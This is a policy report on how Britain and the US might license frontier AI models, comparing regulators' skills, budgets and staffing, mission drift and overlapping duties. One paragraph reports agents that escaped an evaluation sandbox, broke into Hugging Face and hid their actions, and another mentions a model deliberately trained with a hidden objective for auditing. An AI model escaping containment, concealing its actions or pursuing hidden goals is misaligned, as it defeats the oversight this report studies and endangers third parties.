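The European aviation agency could check the redesigned 737 MAX for itself because it had its own engineers. A frontier licensing office would also need its own experts, from fields that rarely work together. Evaluators, security engineers, biologists, lawyers and investigators would all have to work together on Larkspur's application, and some would need clearance to see classified findings.

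### The skills Ofcom has and lacks

| Skill | What Ofcom has | What it would have to build |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Data scientists who study online services | Teams that test models for dangerous abilities |
| Security | Oversight of telecoms networks' security | Assessment of how developers protect weights |
| Biology | Almost nothing | A small permanent team, helped by health and defence laboratories |
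| Offensive hacking | Some knowledge from telecoms security | Testers who can attempt real intrusions |
| Classified findings | Some dealings with security agencies | Secure rooms and isolated computers for testing models |
| Law | Long experience of licences, consultations and appeals | Little |
| Investigation | Staff and powers to demand documents from technology companies | Engineers who can read training records and model logs |
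| Enforcement | Experience of fining large companies | A team that can halt a training run at short notice |

Ofcom is strongest in law, investigation and enforcement. A new body could hire for these fairly easily, because London has plenty of regulatory lawyers and investigators. Ofcom would also have to recruit for most of the skills that are hard to find.

How much the missing skills matter depends on how the rules are written. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments start with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, and make them more specific as knowledge improves. Principles go out of date less quickly than detailed rules but cost more to enforce. A generalist can confirm that Larkspur ran a prescribed test, but it takes a specialist to judge whether a test Larkspur designed was good enough.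 On this plan, the office would depend most on specialists in its early years, when its rules were vaguest. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators now have limited expertise and access to information, and want governments to build up both urgently.

### Whether the tests can support a licence

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues doubted that the American government was ready for this kind of work. They examined whether the technology and institutions needed for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing existed. Experts had not agreed on standards or measurements for qualities such as safety, and saw no clear path to agreement. It was also unclear which part of government should coordinate and enforce the rules, or how to keep their scope from growing too broad. They added that a rule can fail because it does not fit the harm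 it is supposed to prevent, or because its goals conflict.

A licence for a handful of frontier developers avoids some of these problems because its scope is narrow and it does not try to secure accuracy, fairness and privacy all at once. The lack of agreed measurements is harder to avoid, since an office that refuses a licence has to identify a test or standard that the model failed.

Testing has improved since then. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AI Security Institute. Government testers can therefore find faults that a developer has missed, which removes some of the doubt about technical feasibility.

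But finding faults is easier than showing that few remain. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists ten weaknesses that the Commons committee found in British safeguards, including the lack of any definition of unacceptable harms and risk thresholds. So two years after Guha and colleagues wrote, an office could gather much better evidence about Larkspur's model but would still have no agreed standard for passing it.

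Testing has also become more dangerous. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, Rough (2026) describes how agents built on an OpenAI model escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation that summer, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a machine learning company. They also took steps to hide what they had done. An office that runs its own tests of this kind needs engineers who can contain the model, which is a different skill from measuring it.

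### Staff, budgets and pay

The British institute is the best-funded government office of its kind. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, puts its budget at about £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. Its US counterpart, CAISI, gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). CAISI, which the government renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in the autumn, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency.

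The table also includes Ofcom, whose figures are approximate, and the EU's AI Office, for which the European Commission announced a staffing plan in May 2024.

| Office | Staff | Budget | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff (September 2026) | About £66 million a year (September 2026) | Most offers between £65,000 and £145,000 (2025 job advertisements) |
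| US centre | Less than a third of the UK institute's (July 2026) | $10 million, plus about $5 million a year from a loan (2026) | Ordinary federal scale stops just below $200,000 (2026) |
| EU AI Office | More than 140 planned (May 2024) | — | Standard EU pay grid for most staff |
| Ofcom | About 1,500, across all its duties (2025) | Roughly £200 million a year (2025) | Sets its own scales; staff are not civil servants |

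Press comparisons of the British and American budgets differ because of a $10 million loan that the American centre is spending over two years. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report from 30 November, puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. Transformer counted the loan and put the British budget at almost six times the American. Both comparisons fit a British budget of £66 million, which is about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound.

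More funding for the American centre has support in both parties, but little is on the way. H.R. 9363, the bill to give the centre a statutory basis, would provide $20 million a year. Representative Obernolte told a House hearing in July that the centre needed closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At the same hearing Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the centre to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty". Many of Anthropic's 2025 advertisements for research engineers offered base salaries above $300,000, so an evaluator at the top of the ordinary federal scale might give up a third or more of that pay, before counting company shares.

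The British government has funded its AI evaluator far more generously than its regulators. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) compared the £10 million given to existing regulators to build up their AI skills with the £400 million for the AI institute until the end of the decade. Having its own statute does not guarantee a regulator enough money. According to Computer Weekly, the chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission told MPs in February 2026 that its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she called equivalent to a 35 per cent cut.

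### What a host would save

An office's yearly cost has a fixed part, which it pays however few applications it receives, and a variable part that grows with each one:

yearly cost = shared services + specialist core + (cost per application × number of applications)

Shared services are payroll, premises, ordinary computing, recruitment and a board. The specialist core is the laboratory and the permanent experts. Suppose a British office handles 12 applications a year, each costing £1.5 million in staff time, computation and outside advice. The figures below are invented, but they are of the same order as the AI Security Institute's budget. In two of the columns, the office has its own laboratory. In two others, it uses the institute's and keeps only a small team to check the results.

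| £ million a year | Standalone, own laboratory | In a host, own laboratory | Standalone, institute's laboratory | In a host, institute's laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared services | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Specialist core | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 applications | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 56 | 50 | 36 | 30 |

A standalone body would spend £6 million, about 11 per cent of its cost, on services that a host such as Ofcom already has. Using the institute's laboratory would save more, £20 million, and a standalone body could do that as easily as a unit in Ofcom. If the laboratory had no room for the extra work, the institute would have to spend some of that £20 million itself. The £6 million saved by joining a host could also shrink, because an office that tests dangerous models cannot put them on the host's ordinary computers.

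Shared services costing £8 million, about $10 million, would use up the US centre's whole appropriation and leave nothing for testing models. If Congress gave the centre $100 million, the same services would take a tenth of its budget. A tight budget is therefore a good reason to use a host, and that reason is stronger under the FRONTIER Act, which provides no money for its new office.

### Recruiting specialists and losing them

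A small specialist unit can attract people whom a large regulator cannot. An engineer who takes a pay cut usually wants to work on hard problems with colleagues who understand them, and may not want to be the only model evaluator among telecoms economists. Such a unit can also hire quickly, because the person making the offer understands the candidate's work. Mint reports that the British institute's staff came from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that many accepted lower pay.

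But neither the British institute nor the US centre stands alone. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the centre is part of NIST. Even so, Transformer says many people credit the centre with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. A distinct name, a respected leader and some freedom over pay seem to matter more to recruits than a separate statute. A host that put its AI staff on its usual pay grades and spread them across its departments would lose this recruiting advantage.

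A few departures can stop a small unit's work. Suppose an office has six people who can test for hacking ability, and each has a 20 per cent chance of leaving in a given year. If they decide independently, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least three leave in the same year. For a team of 30, the chance of losing at least half is about 1 in 4,000. In practice, people follow respected colleagues who leave, or quit together over a decision they dislike, so both figures are probably too low.

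When specialists leave, a host regulator helps little unless it employs others who can do their work. Ofcom's 1,500 staff, for example, would not help if they could not run the tests. A host can more easily replace a leader. When the US centre lost its director in July, the head of NIST, its host, took over the same week. Such quick cover would be useful in a licensing office where only the director could sign licences.

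### Departures from the US centre in 2026

The centre lost two directors in about three months. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House acted after realising where Burns had worked. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed to MeriTalk that his successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites a department official who said the department had always meant Fall's appointment to be temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, and the centre still had no permanent head in early November.

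The Information reported that the administration was planning in October to move three more senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had stopped publishing its model assessments in June.

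None of this shows that the centre's engineers left in large numbers. The Associated Press mentions departures without counting them, and Transformer found in July that testing and research were continuing. The damage was mostly to leadership and publication. A president could do the same damage to a standalone body, now that he can dismiss its head.

Burns's removal may have a longer-lasting effect on recruitment. Most people who know how to test a frontier model learned to do it at a frontier developer. If people can lose an appointment within days because they once worked at such a company, the government will have fewer candidates, and those who remain may not want to give up a secure job.

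### Should the evaluator also grant licences?

The best place in Britain to find testers for a new regulator is the AI Security Institute (AISI), but policy groups disagree about whether AISI should become the regulator. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wants Parliament to make AISI an independent technical body with no regulatory powers. AISI would set testing standards, monitor developers and publish whether they comply. Existing regulators would handle most enforcement, and ministers could impose penalties until a new regulator was ready, if one proved necessary. The Commons committee also wants AISI to remain a technical adviser, but would create the new regulator now.

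The think tank's main reason is trust. Developers show the AI institute unreleased models voluntarily, and the think tank fears that they would become more guarded if the same people could punish them. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, also thought that the cooperative approach had worked so far. Their support is not wholly independent, since two of them also wrote the think tank's paper. Staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to that paper too, though they did not necessarily endorse every point. Developers have an interest in an evaluator that cannot stop them, but they also know best what would make them less cooperative.

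ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, would turn the AI institute into the regulator. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would keep the institute under the science department but let it license training runs above 10^25 operations, large data centres, and applications built on licensed models. A board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown. The group does not discuss whether companies would cooperate less with the institute once it regulated them.

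ControlAI's plan would also change the kind of staff the institute needs. Data centres would need a licence above 10^17 operations a second, a speed that only 250 of the chips Larkspur uses can reach. A data centre of that size would take more than three years to do a training run of 10^25 operations, so the institute would license many operators that could hardly train a frontier model. It would also license every company that builds an application on a frontier model, though most applications would get automatic approval. This work is closer to Ofcom's routine, high-volume licensing, and it would draw the institute's managers away from testing.

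For the United States, ControlAI proposes an independent agency outside the Commerce Department, with fees from developers and a commission balanced between the parties. It concedes that Congress might reasonably leave the office in Commerce or move it to Energy or Homeland Security. It advises against the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American companies. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have nonetheless considered putting the centre in the Defense Department, now called the Department of War.

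The trust argument is strongest while access is voluntary. A licensing law would make access compulsory, because Larkspur could not release its model without submitting it for tests, but the law could not compel candour. An engineer at Larkspur who suspects that a safeguard is weak might mention it to a researcher at the institute, but would probably consult a lawyer before telling a licensing official.

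Keeping the two bodies apart protects that candour only if the evaluator does not pass everything on to the regulator. The Tony Blair Institute wants the AI institute to share information with regulators so that they can hold developers to account. If it did, Larkspur's lawyers would soon notice and treat a conversation with the AI institute as a conversation with the regulator. If the AI institute withheld the information, the regulator would decide without it.

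American aviation has a partial answer. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, the space agency, instead of to the FAA, which can suspend their licences. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons, and the FAA does not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. A similar rule could let Larkspur's staff report weaknesses to the institute without fear of a fine, though the institute would still pass on anything related to severe danger. Removing names would work less well with six developers than with thousands of pilots, because the regulator could often guess whose model a report described.

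On the other side, a decision-maker who did not run the tests may misread or ignore them. When the US government restricted Mythos and Fable in June, the centre had apparently tested the model only days before, and its director had been briefed on what the model could do. Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers. Merging the tester with the Commerce Department's decision-makers would not have helped much, because the people who settled the matter were outside the department and had no duty to consider the findings. A statute could require whoever signs a licence to respond to the evaluator's findings in writing and explain any departure from them.

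Written reports would still leave out some of what testers know. A report may record that Larkspur's model failed at an intrusion, but not that the tester thought it would have succeeded with another day's work. The regulator needs engineers of its own who can ask testers about such judgments and repeat a test when the answer is unsatisfying. The two bodies could lend each other staff for a year or two, so that both kept people who knew the work.

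An evaluator that also grants licences has a reason to keep quiet about flaws in models it has approved. If it approved Larkspur's model in March and its researchers found a serious flaw in September, publishing the finding would expose its own mistake. A separate evaluator would have less reason to withhold the finding.

For Britain, these arguments favour keeping the institute as the evaluator and giving the regulator a small testing team, whether the regulator stands alone or is a unit in Ofcom. The institute is large enough to lend people without stopping its own research. The US centre is too small to do this, and splitting a $10 million office would probably leave two that could not do their jobs. Until Congress provides much more money, the practical course there is to keep testers and licensing staff in one office and require the testers to publish their findings before anyone decides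 on the licence. However, the testers would then lack the protection from dismissal that a separate evaluator reporting to Congress might still have.

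## Mission drift, neglected duties and excessive caution

Mission drift is a gradual shift of a regulator's effort away from the purpose for which a legislature created it. It can happen even if the regulator has enough engineers and money, its staff are honest and no company is leaning on them. If a regulator handles consumer complaints and also watches for rare catastrophes, it will face daily pressure to deal with the complaints, because people write in, journalists count the backlog and ministers ask about it. Nobody writes in about a catastrophe that did not happen, so the regulator's effort can shift towards complaints.

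### Two duties and one working day

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard model of this problem. A principal, such as a minister, delegates several tasks to an agent, such as a regulator, and sees only imperfect signs of the results. The agent divides its effort among the tasks, and an hour spent on one makes a further hour on any other more burdensome. In the paper's main example, schoolteachers whose pay depends on test scores in basic skills will spend less time on curiosity and good writing, which the tests do not measure.

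Suppose one team at a general regulator handles complaints about chatbots and also looks for catastrophic risks in frontier models. Let *c* be its effort on complaints and *s* its effort on catastrophic risk, in hundreds of hours a month. The figures are invented. The team's private cost of effort is

cost = c² + s² + cs − 90(c + s)

The last term is the satisfaction that the staff take in their work, which is why they do some of each task without any reward. The term *cs* is the shared cost. Ministers can count resolved complaints, so they offer a reward *r* for each unit of work on them, in the form of promotion, praise or a larger budget. They offer nothing for *s*, because they cannot observe it. The staff add effort to each task until one more unit costs them as much as it earns:

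2c + s − 90 = r
c + 2s − 90 = 0

The solution is c = 30 + 2r/3 and s = 30 − r/3.

| Reward for complaints work | Effort on complaints | Effort on catastrophic risk | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 30 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| 60 | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| 90 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Total effort rises with the reward, so ministers would see the regulator working harder and resolving more complaints without noticing that it had stopped looking for catastrophic risks.

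How strong the reward should be depends on what each kind of work is worth to the public. If ministers could count complaints work without error, and took the staff's own costs into account, the best reward in this example would be

best reward = value of complaints work − ½ × value of catastrophe work

where each value is the benefit of one more unit of effort. The half appears because raising the reward removes one unit of catastrophe work for every two units it adds to complaints work. If both kinds are worth 60 a unit, the best reward is 30. If catastrophe work is worth 120, ministers should offer no reward for complaints at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a harsher case, in which staff care only about their total hours. Any reward for the measured task then drives effort on the unmeasured one to zero.

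Ministers cannot solve the problem by rewarding the regulator for years without a catastrophe. Suppose careful oversight halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A careful regulator then has about a 95 per cent chance of a decade without one, and a regulator that neglects the duty entirely has about a 90 per cent chance, so ministers could learn almost nothing from such a decade about which kind they have.

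Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to give one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and another worker the rest, with weaker rewards. They also show that an employer who cannot reward the main task well should be more willing to forbid side tasks, even valuable ones, if they attract more attention than they are worth. This is probably the best theoretical argument for a standalone body. Handling complaints about chatbots is useful work, but legislators might still keep it away from the people who judge whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

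However, the model is about jobs, and a ring-fenced unit with its own staff would separate them just as well as a new institution would. But the host regulator's board would still have both duties and limited time, so if it can move money or people out of the unit, it faces the same temptation as the team in the example. Ring-fencing reduces neglect only as far as it takes decisions about the unit's money and staff away from the board.

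### Careers and conflicting goals

Few regulators pay their staff by results. Officials often work for their reputations and their next job instead, and Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The economics of career concerns, part II*, apply the multitask idea to them. They conclude that having several missions weakens officials' incentives, especially when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders are unsure which ones the agency is pursuing. If Ofcom had a good year, an outsider might not know whether to credit its AI engineers or its broadcasting lawyers, so neither group's work would do much for its reputation.

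The paper also finds that agencies with several missions receive less autonomy. If that is right, legislators may be less willing to give strong legal protection to a regulator with a long list of duties, although they still could. The finding that specialised officials have stronger incentives supports a specialist unit within a general regulator as much as a standalone body.

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applied this theory to American agencies and argued that an agency will neglect a goal that is both hard to measure and in conflict with goals that are easier to measure. Work on a model's hacking ability would help Ofcom oversee the security of telecoms networks, so Ofcom would have some reason to do it well. But refusing Larkspur a licence would not help to meet a target for attracting AI investment, and would probably make it harder to meet.

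Biber stressed that this neglect occurs even when no industry has captured the agency, so replacing its leaders with more public-spirited ones would not cure it. An agency could in principle invent better measures of the goals it neglects, but its history and the professional training of its staff make this difficult. He illustrated this with the US Forest Service, which observers have accused of putting timber ahead of its other goals.

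Economists and political scientists suggest splitting an agency more often than any other remedy, and Congress has tried it several times. Biber thought this was of limited use because many conflicting goals concern the same thing. If one agency managed logging and another managed grazing on the same land, they would have to coordinate constantly, and any body set up to coordinate them would face the same conflict.

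Ofcom's postal duties have almost nothing to do with frontier models, so Parliament could easily separate the two. It would be much harder to separate judging whether Larkspur's model is dangerous from judging whether it is useful enough to release. Both judgements are part of the same decision, so a standalone body would have to make them too.

### The results scores of 144 American agencies

The most direct statistical evidence comes from *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012), a Harvard dissertation that compares 144 US federal agencies. It uses grades from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, the system President George W. Bush's administration used to assess nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. White House budget examiners, working with the agencies, graded each programme's purpose, planning, management and results. Carrigan used only the results grade, which measures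 how far a programme met its goals on a scale from 0 to 100. He combined the grades of 1,062 programmes into one score for each agency, giving more weight to programmes with larger budgets.

He also used a survey of federal employees, which asked whether they knew how their work related to their agency's goals.

| Agency's functions | Number of agencies | Average results score | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the goals |
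|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Regulation and other functions | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

The mixed agencies scored 9 points lower than the others. When Carrigan adjusted for funding and for either the agency's political leaning or its parent department, the gap was about 9.5 points, a fifth of the mixed agencies' average score. Combining other kinds of functions mostly had no clear effect.

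Agencies with a conservative reputation received higher grades, and a difference in reputation about as large as that between the Labor and Interior Departments was associated with 11 more points. Carrigan's controls deal with this political bias fairly well, since it would matter only if it fell more heavily on agencies with mixed functions.

The mixed agencies did equally poorly on their regulatory programmes, which averaged 49.0, and their other programmes, which averaged 48.2. This fits poorly with the theory of neglect, because regulation should have scored worse if it were the hard-to-measure duty. But the examiners graded programmes against stated goals, so a duty whose results nobody can measure may barely have affected the grades. Confusion about goals explained part of the gap, but the mixed agencies still scored significantly lower after Carrigan allowed for the survey answers.

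These results don't really bear on whether to put AI licensing in Ofcom, because Carrigan's mixed agencies combined regulation with something else, such as collecting revenue or making grants. A regulator with ten regulatory programmes and nothing else would fall into his highest-scoring group, which in any case had only 11 members.

Carrigan's *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) finds that agencies with more programmes perform worse, largely because they are more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or firms. On this evidence, the number of Ofcom's duties would matter less than whether it had to take conflicting stances towards the same company, as it would if ministers asked it both to attract AI developers and to license them. A standalone body with those two duties would have the same conflict.

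Carrigan compared different agencies and did not follow any of them through a split, so the 9.5 points are not an estimate of what an agency would gain from one. Nor does he conclude that a split repairs a weak agency. Some agencies may have mixed functions because the problems they handle are hard and tangled, and those problems would remain after a split. His dissertation argues that combining functions can still be better than dividing them, because tasks that serve conflicting goals may need close coordination.

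*Clarity or collaboration* (2017) makes the same argument with a formal model, and adds that coordination becomes more important when confusion about priorities does the most damage. Carrigan's 2017 book, which shares the dissertation's title, challenges commentators who blamed the structure of regulators for the financial crisis, the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear disaster.

Separating groups of staff within an agency has a similar drawback. Carrigan found that it can reduce confusion but makes it harder to gain from close contact. A ring-fenced AI unit would therefore lose some of the benefit of being part of a larger regulator. How much it lost would depend on the regulator's other work. Frontier licensing needs little from the staff who regulate parcels or radio. But withdrawing a licence depends on prompt reports of harm, and the staff who handle complaints about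 AI services may be the first to see them.

### Refusing too much

A single-purpose body avoids some of these problems, but the public may judge it almost entirely by whether it approves dangerous models. If Larkspur's licensing office approved one, everyone could name the victims. The office could also wrongly refuse a safe model, but the patients whom that model would have helped would not know they had missed out.

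Economists developed this argument from the FDA's record. Congress tightened drug approval in 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in Europe and an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the American market. In 1973 Sam Peltzman estimated that the new law had more than halved the flow of new drugs and had cost patients more than it saved them. Other economists replied that drug discovery had also slowed in countries without such a law, so his estimate is probably too high. But the incentive he described, for regulators to be too cautious, was real. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said he could not find one congressional inquiry into a failure to approve a drug, whereas hearings that criticised approvals were too frequent to count.

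The distortion is simple to calculate. An office that served the public would approve a model when

chance of danger × harm < chance of safety × benefit

If a dangerous model would do £50 billion of harm and a safe one would bring £1 billion of benefit, the office should approve any model with less than about a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous. But if the office takes the full blame for harm and bears only a tenth of any lost benefit, its limit falls to 0.2 per cent. It will then refuse Larkspur's model if the model has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, although approval would be worth £490 million to the public on average.

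Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) attributes the FDA's caution to its need to protect its reputation. The agency's power over drug companies depends on doctors, scientists and legislators trusting its judgement. Approving a bad drug damages that trust, and withdrawing the drug does not repair it. The agency can approve a drug later, so it has a reason to wait for more evidence.

Concern for reputation can also speed up a decision. Carpenter (2002) found that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease had more press coverage and richer patient groups. AIDS activists protested outside the agency's headquarters in 1988, which made delay damaging to its reputation, and it then widened early access to experimental drugs. Excessive caution is therefore most likely when the people harmed by delay cannot draw attention to that harm.

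The people who lose when a frontier AI licence is refused can make their objections heard. The applicant is a large company with lawyers and lobbyists, its customers are businesses, and a president may want the model released. Anthropic and OpenAI both objected to the government's interventions of June 2026. The future victims of a catastrophe cannot press their case in this way. Until the first serious disaster, a frontier licensing body therefore seems more likely to approve too much than to refuse too much. A disaster could quickly make it more cautious, as thalidomide did for drug regulators.

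Whether a regulator is too cautious also depends on the stakes. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated in 2019 that the usual statistical standard for drug trials was too strict for the deadliest diseases and too lenient for some milder ones. The same reasoning would justify a very strict standard for a model that might kill thousands of people, and a looser one for a model whose worst plausible failure was expensive but limited.

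A general regulator might not strike a better balance. Its board would hear more about the benefits of new technology, but the regulator would also have more to lose, because one disastrous approval could weaken its authority over broadcasters and phone companies as well.

### An office in search of work

A frontier licensing body that oversees six developers may have quiet years, and its leaders will want to show that it is still needed. The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that officials generally seek larger budgets, and a wider remit is one way to get them. The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought this too simple. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), he described agencies that turned down new tasks to protect their autonomy. The FBI under J. Edgar Hoover, for example, stayed out of drug enforcement for decades.

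Biber gives the example of the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. After Congress passed environmental laws in the late 1960s and early 1970s, the Corps responded partly by expanding into environmental restoration. The Corps was not a single-purpose regulator, and the change did some good, so the case shows only that agencies can find new work when their old work attracts criticism.

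An AI licensing body could expand without new legislation if it set the compute threshold above which developers need a licence. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25 would bring in more developers, more fees and more staff. It might also be the right response to better algorithms, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether the body was responding to technical change or trying to grow. A statute could help by allowing a lower threshold only after a separate evaluator had found a dangerous ability in models below the old one.

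Expansion would also bring back the problem that a standalone body was meant to avoid. With a hundred routine applications a year, its managers could measure performance by the number processed, and the few difficult applications would have to compete for their attention, as they would under ControlAI's broad licensing plan.

### Ranked objectives, deadlines and covert tests

Legislatures can limit neglect by ranking a regulator's objectives. Congress told the National Park Service to provide for visitors' enjoyment, but only in ways that leave the parks "unimpaired". Biber points out that the agency still has to decide how much building is too much, so the ranking reduces the conflict but doesn't eliminate it.

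British banking law ranks a regulator's duties in a similar way. The Prudential Regulation Authority's general objective is the safety and soundness of firms. Competition is a secondary objective, and in 2023 Parliament added another, growth and international competitiveness. In 2025 a House of Lords committee complained that the financial regulators were still too averse to risk. This suggests the ranking protected safety, as Parliament intended, but did little to reduce excessive caution. Ofcom has had to consider economic growth since 2024. If Parliament gave it frontier licensing without ranking its licensing and growth duties, its board could cite growth to justify leniency towards Larkspur.

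A duty to weigh the effects of delay counters excessive caution. American law already tells the FDA to review products promptly as well as to ensure that drugs are safe and effective, but an agency can easily satisfy such a general instruction on paper. The best evidence on how to make an agency take an unwelcome consideration seriously comes from the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. By 2002, agencies were producing about 500 full statements and 50,000 shorter assessments a year.

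Biber thinks the law's most important effect may have been to make agencies run by engineers hire biologists and other specialists, who brought different priorities. But some agencies kept these specialists away from real decisions or paid contractors to write the assessments, and critics complained that the assessments often came after the agency had decided. An AI statute could similarly require the office to employ a few people to estimate what the public would lose from a refusal or delay, and to publish their estimate with the decision.

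Deadlines are a less precise tool, but their effects are easier to measure. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees, and in return the agency has committed to review deadlines. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster approval had saved at least 140,000 years of life and caused the loss of at most 56,000.

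Deadlines also did some harm. In the same year, Carpenter and two co-authors reported that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times, though FDA staff disputed some of the data. This is the multitask problem within an agency's main job, because reviewers could meet a visible deadline by taking less care without anyone noticing. The safest deadline for a frontier licence would require the office to explain a late decision publicly, but a missed deadline should never result in automatic approval.

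Separate reporting can help with both neglect and excessive caution, provided the reports cover both speed and safety. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that fees pay for 65 per cent of the FDA's work, and notes that applicants receive regular reports on how the agency used their fees and whether it met its deadlines. Companies that want quick decisions therefore get good information about speed. An AI office could also publish the staff time it spent on each application, its reasons for refusals, and any serious incidents involving models it had approved. If the AI unit sat within a larger regulator, separate accounts would let Parliament see whether the unit's money had moved to other work. But hours and spending measure only effort, so they would not show whether the unit's reviews were careful.

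Quality is harder to measure, although covert tests can partly measure it. In 2015 undercover investigators got mock explosives and banned weapons through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Years without a successful attack had not shown how weak the checks were. The government reassigned the acting head of the agency responsible soon after the press reported the result.

A similar test is possible for AI. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it, and three found the objective. A separate evaluator could occasionally submit such a model to a licensing office without telling the reviewers. If ministers in the earlier example could reward work on catastrophic risk as well as complaints, at 60 for each, the team would put 50 units of effort into each, instead of 70 into complaints and 10 into catastrophic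 risk. The evaluator would have to keep changing the hidden faults, because reviewers would otherwise learn to find only those.

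## Overlapping duties, and designs between separation and merger

Even a licensing office that does its job well can miss a danger if another regulator holds part of the evidence. Once a company puts a frontier model into a product, a single fault can be a safety failure, a data breach and an online harm at once, and several regulators may have the power to act.

### Larkspur's assistant and three regulators

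Suppose a company called Larkspur owns a search engine and a social network, and Britain has a standalone licensing body alongside Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. Larkspur gets a licence to release its model and adds the model to both services as an assistant. On the second day, users notice that the assistant repeats passages from other people's private messages, including home addresses and passwords. On the fourth day, a security researcher shows that the assistant can break into a common make of office router, which it had failed to do in the release tests.

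The ICO probably hears first, because a company has 72 hours to report a leak of personal data that puts people at risk. The company must also warn the people affected if the risk to them is high. The ICO can demand documents and order Larkspur to stop using the data. William Malcolm of the ICO told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that new powers would soon let the ICO compel witnesses and require technical reports at the company's expense.

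Ofcom learns of the problem from complaints and the press. The Online Safety Act requires a service to reassess its risks before any significant change (Mondaq, *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms*, 2026), so Ofcom asks whether Larkspur did this before adding the assistant. If Ofcom thinks Larkspur broke the law, it must issue a provisional decision and consider the company's reply before imposing a fine. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Mann, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, 2026).

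Ofcom can do little about the router, because hacking advice given in a private chat is generally outside the Act unless the assistant searches the web or the user can share the answer with others. The same answer could therefore be regulated in Larkspur's search engine but not on its social network.

Larkspur sends the licensing body an incident report, as its licence requires. The body asks the AI Security Institute to repeat the researcher's test, and on the sixth day the body is ready to suspend the licence.

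All three regulators have acted promptly, but no one has connected the two faults. The ICO knows that some of the leaked passwords belong to office networks, and the licensing body knows that the model can attack the routers on those networks. Each regards its half of the problem as serious but manageable, although the two faults together give an attacker a way into thousands of offices.

Larkspur's lawyers have three demands for the same logs, each with its own format and deadline. Some of the orders also conflict. The ICO wants Larkspur to delete the leaked messages from its logs, while the licensing body wants every log kept as evidence. Larkspur has to warn the affected users, but the licensing body wants it to say nothing until the router's manufacturer has fixed the flaw. Stopping the leak may mean retraining the model, since Malcolm told MPs that it may be impossible to delete data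 that a model has learned. But retraining would need the licensing body's approval and a new risk assessment for Ofcom.

### The same week with one regulator

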